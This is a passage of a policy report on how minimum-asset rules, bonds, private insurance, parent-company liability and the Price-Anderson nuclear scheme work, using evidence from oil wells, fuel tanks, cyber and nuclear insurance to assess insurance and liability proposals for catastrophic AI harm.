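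The bonds have been less successful at paying for the damage that remains. *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas, found that the bonds of bankrupt companies covered less than 16% of what the state spent plugging wells in fiscal year 2015. Mother Jones (2025) reported that regulators knew of more than 10,000 orphan wells. Nationally, Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* examined large oil and gas companies that went bankrupt between 2018 and 2020, and found that their bonds covered less than a fifth of the environmental liabilities the companies had estimated.

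These shortfalls do not contradict Boomhower's findings, since companies might have abandoned even more wells without the rule. Together they suggest that a bond can improve safety even if it is far too small to pay for the harm, because the worst companies struggle to find anyone who will guarantee them. But victims may still go unpaid even if every firm in an industry has a bond.

### Private insurance for fuel tanks

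Underground fuel tanks allow a more direct test of whether premiums that vary with risk make firms safer. Under federal rules issued in 1988, filling stations and other tank owners must have cover for cleaning up leaks and compensating anyone the leaks harm. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and a tax on fuel covered most of the cost.

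Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher fuel tax, and Indiana kept its fund too. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One company's basic premium in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. An owner replacing a tank could save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years by choosing a double-walled model, which cost at most about $3,000 extra. Another insurer refused to cover old steel tanks with no protection against rust.

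After the change, Michigan's leak rate fell from 6.5 to 2.6 a year per 100 sites, counting both active and closed sites. The rate in Illinois fell from 5.2 to 2.8, partly because owners in every state had to meet new federal standards for tanks. Michigan's drop was larger by 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, almost a quarter of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

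Sites closed at almost the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, so the difference did not arise simply because Michigan lost more filling stations. The leak rate among active sites also fell more in Michigan. Owners may have bought better tanks, or the leakiest sites may have been the ones that closed. These explanations are hard to separate because the data lack installation dates for 14% of the tanks in Michigan and 53% in Illinois.

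A bigger weakness is that only one state made the switch. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve under any system. The study's margins of error allow for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for the possibility that Michigan's rate would have fallen faster anyway.

Private insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, since one insurer raised its premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues doubt that hidden leaks explain much of the result. Regulators inspect the ground when an owner removes a tank, and failing to report a suspected leak can cost $11,000 a day. An owner who hides a leak may also be unable to sell the site.

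The study compares risk-based premiums with a flat fee, and supports Shavell's view that insurance improves safety when insurers can observe how careful firms are and charge careless ones more. Because all the tanks in the study had some form of cover, it does not show what happens when a government makes uninsured firms insure. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, make a broader case for insurance in this industry, arguing that fines after a leak do not deter small firms that can declare bankruptcy, and that firms ignore rules requiring them to manage their risks well.

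### Making the parent company pay

A legislature can also put more money at stake by making a company such as the firm's parent, lender or main contractor share the liability. Shavell explains that this has much the same effect as insurance. A parent company will insist on more care if it can see how its subsidiary behaves. Otherwise, it may not improve the subsidiary's care at all.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion puts its AI system in a subsidiary that owns $10 billion. In the running example, the subsidiary spends nothing on care and leaves a 10% risk. If the parent had to pay for the harm, it would want the subsidiary to spend $9 billion on care, because the parent's own $1 trillion would be at stake.

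In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Federal courts in some regions had previously held parents liable more readily than courts elsewhere, so the decision changed the law more in those regions. Akey and Appel compared the affected subsidiaries with others and found that the decision increased toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. Emissions seem to have risen because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more.

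This is useful evidence that parent companies influence how carefully their subsidiaries behave. But Akey and Appel measured emissions that factories report themselves, most of which are routine. A parent company can monitor routine pollution much more easily than a small chance of disaster, so parent liability might have a weaker effect on catastrophic risks from AI.

### How firms escape

Larger liabilities give companies a reason to move dangerous work to firms with fewer assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared American industries that exposed workers to different levels of long-term danger. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Their evidence is indirect, because they counted companies and did not track whether hazardous work moved from large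 firms to small ones. Small companies might have multiplied for other reasons.

Oil shipping offers a clearer example of how a single company responded. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 increased tanker owners' liability and required them to show they could pay, but it generally did not make the owner of the oil liable for a spill from someone else's ship. That year, Royal Dutch Shell announced that it would stop using its own tankers to deliver crude oil to most American ports, which left the work to independent shipowners. These owners often put each tanker in a separate company, as the New York taxi owners did with their cabs. An AI developer could similarly leave the riskiest uses of its model to small deployers.

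Companies can also sell a liability before it falls due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that oil and gas wells with low revenues are especially likely to pass to companies with low revenues. These wells then produce about as much as similar wells that did not change hands, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) says the data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, and that the sales may also save some costs. A small company may be able to run an old well more cheaply, so avoiding liability may not be the only motive.

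Firms can also delay when the duty applies. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that companies often keep a well producing a tiny amount of oil because plugging it would cost tens of thousands of dollars. They can put off that expense as long as the well officially produces.

A minimum-asset rule is also easy to evade if it ignores debt. Boomhower notes that a company could escape liability by borrowing against everything it owns, if its lenders were paid before its victims. Texas limits this by giving the state's claim for environmental costs priority over secured loans. People injured by an AI system would usually have no such priority, so a rule for AI developers should count only assets that victims could reach.

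The Texas data are also somewhat reassuring about companies that divide themselves up. About 1,200 of the 10,489 producers in Boomhower's data had reported being related to another producer. When Boomhower treated each related group as a single company, the results hardly changed. This check could not detect owners who had concealed their connections.

### What would carry over to AI

A solvency test before entry would be fairly easy to apply to AI, because a regulator can check a company's accounts or insurance certificate without understanding how its model works. Even a fairly modest requirement would affect small companies. If a developer had to show that it could pay $20 billion, a start-up worth $1 billion would have to find an insurer, a guarantor or a richer owner.

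It would be harder to decide how much each developer should have to show. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* explains that the size of a Texas bond depends on how many wells a company has. That number is a rough guide to the cost of plugging them. The harm an AI developer could cause depends much less on anything a regulator could count. One model that millions of people can download may be more dangerous than 20 specialised ones. A single minimum would keep out small companies with harmless products, while a richer company with a very dangerous model could meet it easily.

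Insurers could also reward AI developers for precautions that insurers can check, such as a working shutdown system or an outside team that tests each model before release. This approach suits fuel tanks because an inspector can see what a tank is made of and engineers know that bare steel rusts. If premiums for AI developers depended only on visible precautions, developers would have a reason to focus on those and neglect care that is hard to observe, such as following up strange test results.

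The biggest difference is how often accidents happen. According to Yin and colleagues, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American fuel tanks have 6,300 new leaks a year, and each costs an average of about $125,000 to clean up. Boomhower put the average damage from an orphan well at about $120,000, though that figure depends on many uncertain assumptions. When harms are this common and small, insurers can compare thousands of claims, learn which precautions work, and survive their own mistakes.

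An insurer of AI catastrophes could not learn in this way. Suppose it covered ten developers, each of which took efficient care and had a 1% chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar accident. It should expect one accident in ten years, or about three if the developers were as careless as the uninsured firm in the example. Ten years without an accident would be fairly likely if all ten were careful, but would also happen about one time in 25 if all were careless. Even after a decade, the insurer would have only weak evidence about the group and almost none about any particular developer.

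Smaller AI accidents, such as wrong medical doses or faulty legal advice, are more common than catastrophes, but a developer's record of them would help an insurer price the risk of a catastrophe only if the same precautions prevented both.

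## Would insurers cover catastrophic AI harm, and would they make it less likely?

Insurers already sell cover for chatbots that give false answers and for AI agents that go wrong at work. They sell almost no cover for an AI catastrophe, and some large insurers are excluding AI risks from their ordinary policies. A law could push them to cover catastrophes, but this would make AI safer only if insurers could find out how careful developers are and had enough of their own money at stake to act on what they found.

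### What insurers sell in 2026

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 ways AI can cause a loss with 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses, as of May 2026. Public material revealed the insurer's position in about a third of the 1,430 combinations. Just over half of those were express offers of cover, more than a quarter were older policies that neither clearly cover AI nor exclude it, and a fifth were exclusions. The share of express cover is probably overstated, because a contract may promise less than the marketing the study relied on.

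Specialist firms sell much of the insurance that expressly covers AI harm, and the limits are low. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. At the US government's figure of $13.7 million per life, $50 million would pay for fewer than four deaths.

Insurers have not started with the most common losses. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study of 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found no incidents of model drift, in which a model slowly becomes less accurate as the world changes, yet seven insurance products cover it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

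Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that do not mention AI, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC. For example, a lawyer who files a brief with citations invented by a chatbot may claim on an ordinary malpractice policy whose price did not account for AI. Insurers made a similar mistake with cyberattacks. After the 2017 NotPetya malware led to claims on policies written without cyberattacks in mind, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to state whether their property policies covered such attacks.

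Many insurers now deal with the ambiguity by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause excluding harm from generative AI to general liability policies, which businesses buy against injury and damage claims. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators to approve their own exclusions. Berkley's would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

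Regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests, according to Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Allen, who wrote the paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes four proposals:

- a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency
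- a working group on AI at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state insurance regulators
- a government backstop, introduced in stages and modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on paying for nuclear accidents
- licences for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems.

The database and working group would mainly help insurers price ordinary failures, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. The verifiers could help insurers price both, but in most current proposals developers would choose and pay them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money.

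### Why catastrophic AI harm is hard to insure

Insurers prefer risks whose losses are independent, so that customers don't all suffer large losses in the same year. They also want to be able to estimate how likely a loss is, cap its size, and see how careful the customer is. Ordinary AI failures meet these conditions fairly well, but catastrophes do not.

When claims are independent, insurers can hold much less money than they have promised to pay. Suppose an insurer sells $50 million policies to 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims a year. If the companies' accidents are independent, it will get more than 20 claims in fewer than two years out of 1,000, so $1 billion will nearly always cover a year's claims.

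Now suppose all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that its developer releases a faulty update. The fault would reach every company at about the same time. The average loss is the same as before, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 billion in the other. So it needs far more capital, and investors expect a return on that capital. The table assumes they want 5% a year and leaves out the insurer's other expenses.

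| | Independent accidents | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $500 million | $500 million |
| Capital needed for a very bad year | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly return to investors | $50 million | $2.5 billion |
| Premium per company | $550,000 | $3 million |

The shared model makes insurance more than five times as expensive, although each company is no more likely to have an accident. Insurers usually spread their risk by selling to customers in different trades and countries, but that doesn't help if those customers all use the same model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

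Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses accumulating across many insurers' customers in this way. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now. A company with an AI insurance policy might therefore have no cover when the model it depends on fails everywhere. It could protect itself by keeping a backup model from another developer, although both models might share a weakness.

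A catastrophe caused by one developer creates a different problem, because it would lead to one enormous liability instead of thousands of moderate ones. An insurer could spread that risk only across the few companies that build the most advanced models. These companies use similar methods and face the same attackers, so an accident at one may mean that the others are more dangerous than insurers thought.

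The likelihood of a loss is hard to estimate even for ordinary AI failures. Armilla and AIUC had sold liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues studied the market, and no AI insurer had published detailed claims data. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months, so insurers may learn little about this year's agents from last year's claims.

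Insurers can limit their own losses by capping what each policy pays, but this does not limit the harm. A $50 million policy pays $50 million whether an accident costs $60 million or $1 trillion, and victims must seek the rest from other sources. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few would cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% typically for cyber insurance. He expects insurers would probably offer no coverage above $500 million, which is consistent with Anthropic's warning to investors that there might be no insurer able to cover a catastrophe.

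Those prices are very high for a rare event. If a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit covered only average claims, the insurer would be expecting to pay the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. Much of the price would probably compensate the insurer for uncertainty and for holding capital.

Insurers can partly observe how careful a developer is. They can hire experts to attack a model and see whether its safeguards hold, and Trout points out that this is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. But everyday diligence is hard to observe, and insurers cannot predict who will try to misuse the model after its release.

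### When an insurer's monitoring outweighs moral hazard

Trout has developed a framework for predicting when insurance reduces harm. It starts with how far a firm's care falls short without insurance. Insurance then lowers that care through moral hazard, while the insurer's inspections, conditions and risk-based prices raise it. The firm becomes safer only if the insurer's efforts have the larger effect. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if developers had to insure, although he says the company did not fund the research.

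Insurance could make the firm with $100 billion that might do $1 trillion of harm safer or more dangerous, depending on how much of its spending on precautions the insurer can verify. Uninsured, the firm spends $2.2 billion on care and leaves a 3.2% risk. Suppose it buys full cover, and the insurer requires every precaution it can verify but cannot reward any others. The firm then takes only the required precautions. The risk falls to 2% if the insurer can verify $4 billion of precautions, but rises to 5% if it can verify only $1 billion.

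Trout finds evidence from other industries that insurance can make harm more or less likely. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase it, while insurance for large oil spills and leaking waste tanks seems to make them less common. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer. But these drivers were already safer than average, and the most reckless AI developers may be the least willing to accept inspection.

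Some features of AI development should make monitoring easier. The most advanced developers are few and large, so an insurer can afford to send engineers to each one. Trout's contacts in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones. Insurers often enter a new market by selling small policies and learning about the risk from the claims, but this is too dangerous when one claim could ruin them. They therefore have a reason to study a catastrophic risk before they cover it.

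Insurers face other difficulties. Most people who understand advanced AI work for the developers, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Courts have decided few relevant cases, so an insurer cannot be sure which accidents its customers would have to pay for. Trout also finds that insurers have struggled to reduce losses from deliberate attacks, because criminals change their methods in response.

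Trout concludes that requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them and would spread their attention over many small customers. He would instead require only the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover each for specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He would also bar them from using captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and a captive is unlikely to challenge its owner.

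Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell a $2 billion policy, so Trout expects that either developers would have to insure each other or the government would have to make insurers share the risk. In either case, the insurer would specialise in AI catastrophes and probably have no competitors. Trout thinks this would encourage it to invest in safety research, because no rival could use the results to win its customers.

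A $2 billion policy would still affect developers mainly through inspections and conditions rather than its price. Even a premium of 10% of the limit would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The company would not spend billions of dollars on safety to halve that premium.

Like the developer, the insurer would have too little at stake, because it would bear only a small part of the harm. If a precaution cut the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, it would save society $10 billion on average but the insurer only $20 million. The insurer would have no reason to pay more than that for an inspection, however useful. Trout suggests that higher limits would add little beyond some point, because developers and insurers would already be doing most of what they could. That may be true of precautions that are cheap to check,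 but it seems unlikely for ones that would cost a developer billions or delay its next model.

### What cyber insurance failed to do

Abraham and Schwarcz questioned the idea that insurers act as private regulators in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, they argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer that customer a lower premium the next year. Insurers may also underprice policies to win business, or encourage customers to comply superficially and hide damaging information. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective.

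In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff similarly argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages developers to be safer. Their main evidence is cyber insurance. Insurers have sold cyber policies for decades but have found it hard to measure how secure each company is, so premiums depend heavily on a customer's size and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore save little on its premium.

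Liability insurers can also reduce what they pay without preventing any harm. Trout accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that, after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing what they found with the victim company. This avoided creating evidence that the company had been negligent, but also made it harder for the company to learn what had gone wrong. An AI developer's insurer might do the same after a near miss, which could leave the developer unaware of a fault that later causes a catastrophe.

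Trout answers part of the criticism in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Cyber insurers used to rely on yearly questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic protections to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* is even more positive, and credits insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security at countless companies. It offers AI insurers a model, but a company that answers a questionnaire well is not necessarily secure.

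Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but American cyber insurers still paid out only about 32 cents in claims for every dollar of premium. Their policies excluded or limited coverage for many of the worst losses. These profits suggest that insurers charged enough overall, but not that they made customers safer, because an insurer can profit from careless customers if their premiums are high enough.

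Trout's better reply is that crude prices can still discourage risky activity. If a premium rises with the number of people who use a model, wider deployment costs the developer more, even if the insurer cannot tell how careful the developer is. This is useful if the main danger is that companies deploy AI too quickly. But the premium would have to be large enough to affect how quickly they deploy, and a $200 million bill would hardly slow a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

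Changes in the law could make it harder for insurers to profit from secrecy. Trout supports requiring developers to disclose incidents and holding them strictly liable for certain catastrophes. Under strict liability, a developer would gain less from hiding its carelessness, but it could still try to hide that its model caused the harm, so disclosure rules would remain necessary.

Trout finds a more encouraging example in nuclear insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that specialises in nuclear power, employs engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. The rate of serious safety incidents at American plants has fallen by more than 90%. Government regulators and the industry's own inspectors also oversaw the plants, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. An AI insurer would also have fewer agreed standards to inspect against than a nuclear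 insurer does.

### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well with very little data. According to Trout, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report put the figure at once in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right.

Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not considered. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and they then cut back terrorism cover or stopped selling it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers did fairly well because they had planned for epidemics. Business-interruption insurers had not realised that a pandemic could affect them, and lost heavily.

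When past losses are scarce, insurers can build a catastrophe model, which breaks a disaster into steps and estimates each one. Suppose experts estimate a 20% chance each year that a capable group will try to use an AI model to shut down a power grid, a 10% chance that the group gets past the developer's safeguards, and a 5% chance that the attack then succeeds. Multiplied together, these give a 0.1% chance of disaster a year. For a policy that would pay $2 billion, claims would average $2 million a year.

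Small disagreements about the steps can greatly change the result. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, average claims could range from about $74,000 to $54 million. An insurer that dislikes uncertainty would charge close to the upper figure or refuse to sell the policy. Trout (2024) proposes involving independent experts in modelling AI risks for a government insurance scheme, but experts might disagree by at least this much.

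A catastrophe model can still help an insurer decide which precautions to require. If better safeguards would reduce the probability of the second step from 10% to 5%, they would halve the risk of this disaster, whether that risk was originally 0.1% or 1%. The insurer would know that the safeguards deserved a large percentage discount, even if it was unsure what premium to charge.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying the US Treasury's terrorism exercise. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers how much they would lose. All but the smallest insurers in the relevant markets must take part. A data company combines their answers, so the Treasury sees only totals. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack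 on a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues think a similar exercise for AI would help insurers and officials notice dangers they had missed and prepare for them. They acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global or set off further disasters, which would make it much harder to model than one attack in Virginia.

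The exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost, but an insurer also needs to know how likely it is. Under a policy with a $2 billion limit, the insurer would pay the same $2 billion whether a catastrophe costs $100 billion or $240 billion, but the right premium doubles if the catastrophe is twice as likely. Insurers would still need expert estimates to set a price.

The exercise could be more useful for finding hidden concentrations of risk. Suppose the Treasury asked every insurer what it would owe if the most widely used AI model failed for a week. Insurers would have to check which customers relied on that model and which old policies might cover their losses. Some might discover that thousands of their policies could face claims at once. They could then charge for the risk, limit it or exclude it before a real failure.

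### Cover that rises with a model's capabilities

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become capable of doing more harm. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments might make developers prove they could pay damages "commensurate with the potential harms" of their systems. Testers would have to find out what each model could do before a regulator set the amount.

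For example, a law might require $100 million of cover for a model that gives attackers little help, $10 billion for one that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, and $100 billion for one that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. These tiers would not keep out small companies with harmless products, as a single high minimum would, but a small company with a very dangerous model could not release it unless someone agreed to guarantee $100 billion.

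The amount of cover a developer needed would depend on what its model could do, but the premium could also depend on how well the developer controlled it. Of two developers with equally capable models, the one with better safeguards could pay less for the same cover. Insurers would in effect decide who could release dangerous models, because a developer that no insurer would cover would have to make its model safer or less capable, or keep it off the market.

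That is more than insurers can do today. If Trout is right that they would sell no more than about $500 million of cover, no developer could meet the higher requirements in this example through ordinary insurance. Weil and colleagues would also let developers prove their ability to pay in other ways, so Anthropic, with about $210 billion in cash, could meet even the $100 billion requirement from its own funds. Victims would then be more likely to be paid, but no insurer would inspect the company. Trout's ban on captives is meant to guarantee an outside inspector, but his $2 billion of cover would pay for only a small part of a catastrophe. A law could combine the two proposals by requiring a large total and making every developer buy the first few hundred million dollars from an independent insurer.

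Developers would have a strong incentive to cheat on tests of dangerous capabilities. In the example, a developer could avoid guaranteeing another $90 billion by making its model appear unable to help with biological weapons. Independent testers would need full access to the model, and would have to retest it when the developer improved it or users found ways to get more out of it.

Insurance also depends on a strong liability rule. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their risks unless the companies are legally liable for them. If courts rarely made developers pay for harm, liability insurers would expect few claims and have little reason to demand safer models, even if the policies were large.

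Weil's near-miss damages would give insurers more reason to monitor the risk. In the earlier example with five expected near misses, each one would cost the developer $2 billion, enough to exhaust a policy with Trout's proposed minimum coverage. The insurer could not assume that the risk of catastrophe would probably never lead to a claim. It would want to inspect the developer before the first near miss, and it would learn more about the danger from each one.

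Some American states, including California, do not allow insurance for punitive damages, so their legislatures would first have to let insurers pay such awards. If a disaster ended the legal system without any near misses beforehand, no one would ever sue the developers or file a claim with their insurers.

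## Who could pay for losses larger than private insurers can bear?

If a disaster leaves the courts working but costs more than insurers will cover, the rest of the money has to come from other developers, outside investors or the state. The United States has had such an arrangement for nuclear power since 1957, and several proposals for AI borrow from it. The nuclear arrangement gives victims dependable compensation up to a limit, but its charges give the owner of a badly run reactor little reason to run it better.

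### How American reactor owners share the cost of an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act after utilities had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Under the Act, a reactor's owner takes on all liability for harm to the public, and must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out where the money comes from:

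- **Private insurance.** The owner of each site buys $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers.
- **Payments from all reactor owners.** If the harm exceeds $500 million, owners share the excess, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. This adds about $15 billion.
- **A surcharge.** If that may not be enough, owners pay up to 5% more, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
- **Congress.** The owners owe nothing beyond that limit, and Congress must decide whether victims need more.

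The first layer is cheap. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the $500 million limit. Trout expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for catastrophic AI risks. But the $500 million has to last for the site's whole lifetime, according to American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells this cover.

Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to prove every year that they could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or accounts that show enough cash. If an owner still fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on its behalf, claim the owner's property and suspend its licence. To protect owners' finances, the rules limit payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for all the money.

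At the official value of a life, $16.3 billion would compensate for about 1,200 deaths. Anthropic has roughly 13 times as much cash, so a scheme for AI would need to be far larger to add much to what the richest developers could already pay.

### Better at compensation than at care

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is the largest test of the Act so far. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No accident has yet used up the first layer of insurance, so owners have never had to make the shared payments.

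Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), supporters answer that victims might otherwise wait longer for less money. The limit's value to the industry depends on how likely such an accident is. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $90 billion of harm. The industry would pay $16.3 billion, and the other $73.7 billion would fall on victims or taxpayers. The expected value of that protection is about $740,000 a year, or two-thirds of the average premium. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected value would be $7.4 million a year.

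Without the limit, however, a single owner might pay victims less than they could collect under the Act. If a utility with one reactor and $5 billion in assets had an accident that did $16.3 billion of harm, victims could collect at most $5.5 billion from the utility and its insurer, compared with the full $16.3 billion under the Act.

The utility would contribute only $166 million to that sum, the same as the owner of any other large reactor. It would lose its plant and perhaps its customers' trust, but the Act reduces the damages it could owe from $5 billion to $166 million. An owner also cannot lower its share by running its reactor more safely. A plant with six small reactors of 120 megawatts each counts as one reactor, so its owner would owe $166 million instead of nearly $1 billion, whatever the risk. The fees that the government once charged for its own promise to cover nuclear damage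 did not reward safety either. Trout explains that they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave owners no reason to take more care once they had chosen its size.

Inspections have done more than these charges to encourage care. Reactor owners must join the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the institute once forced out a utility's two most senior executives. The utility had ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

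But the shared payments, which Congress introduced in the 1970s, had not been enough to make owners set up the institute before Three Mile Island.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japanese law did not limit a reactor owner's liability. But the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant, had to hold only ¥120 billion of cover for the site, then about $1.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that harm to the public from the 2011 accident has exceeded $90 billion.

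TEPCO could not pay that much, so the government created a fund to supply the money for compensating victims. In 2012 the government put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took control of the company. By the end of 2016 it had raised the limit on the fund's help from ¥5 trillion to ¥13.5 trillion, about $115 billion at the time. This help also covered decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil.

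TEPCO and Japan's other reactor owners are to repay most of the state's help from their revenues over several decades. Unlimited liability therefore had some practical effect, because it let the state keep collecting from TEPCO after the company's existing money had run out. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the law would cap the owners' liability at $47.8 billion, about half the harm.

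The other Japanese companies' payments raised money, but the companies had not known before the accident that they would have to contribute, so the payments could not have given them a reason to check TEPCO's tsunami defences. In any AI scheme that relies on developers to watch one another, the developers would have to know in advance what they could lose.

### A limit on what AI developers owe

Trout would apply much of the American model to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a fixed limit and would have to carry insurance. No other company would be liable. Insurers would charge premiums in advance, inspect developers and pay victims.

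Legislators would first have to define these events. Trout suggests defining them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the kind of threat, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity should have. If hackers used a model to help shut down a power grid, for example, the developer's insurer could argue that the hackers would have succeeded without the model.

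Making only the developer liable would help insurers provide more cover. If victims could also sue the cloud provider and every company that used the model, each would need its own policy, and insurers would have to hold money against claims on all of them. With only the developer liable, insurers could use that money to back one larger policy.

This would be bad for victims if the developer were poor. Suppose a hospital group with $20 billion uses a model from a start-up that has $100 million in assets and insurance, and the model does $5 billion of harm. If only the start-up is liable, victims receive 2% of their losses. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, instead uses joint and several liability, which lets victims collect the whole award from any liable company. If the hospital group shared liability, it could pay them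 in full, and it would have a reason to choose and supervise the model carefully.

Trout answers that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that users have less control as models become more autonomous. This seems right when a fault is hidden inside a model, but less so when a company connects an ordinary model to dangerous equipment.

Trout argued in 2024 that a limit on liability would not weaken developers' incentives if it were well above what they could pay, and that raising it much above $200 billion would probably not make them any more careful. Anthropic is now worth $1.3 trillion. In the earlier example of a disaster that kills a million people, a company with that much to lose spends about $10 billion on care and leaves a 0.9% risk of the disaster. If it could lose only $200 billion, it would spend $3.5 billion and leave a 2.2% risk. The prospect of losing customers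 might make up some of the difference, and Trout may be right that useful precautions eventually run out. But for the richest developers, a $200 billion limit would protect money that victims could otherwise reach.

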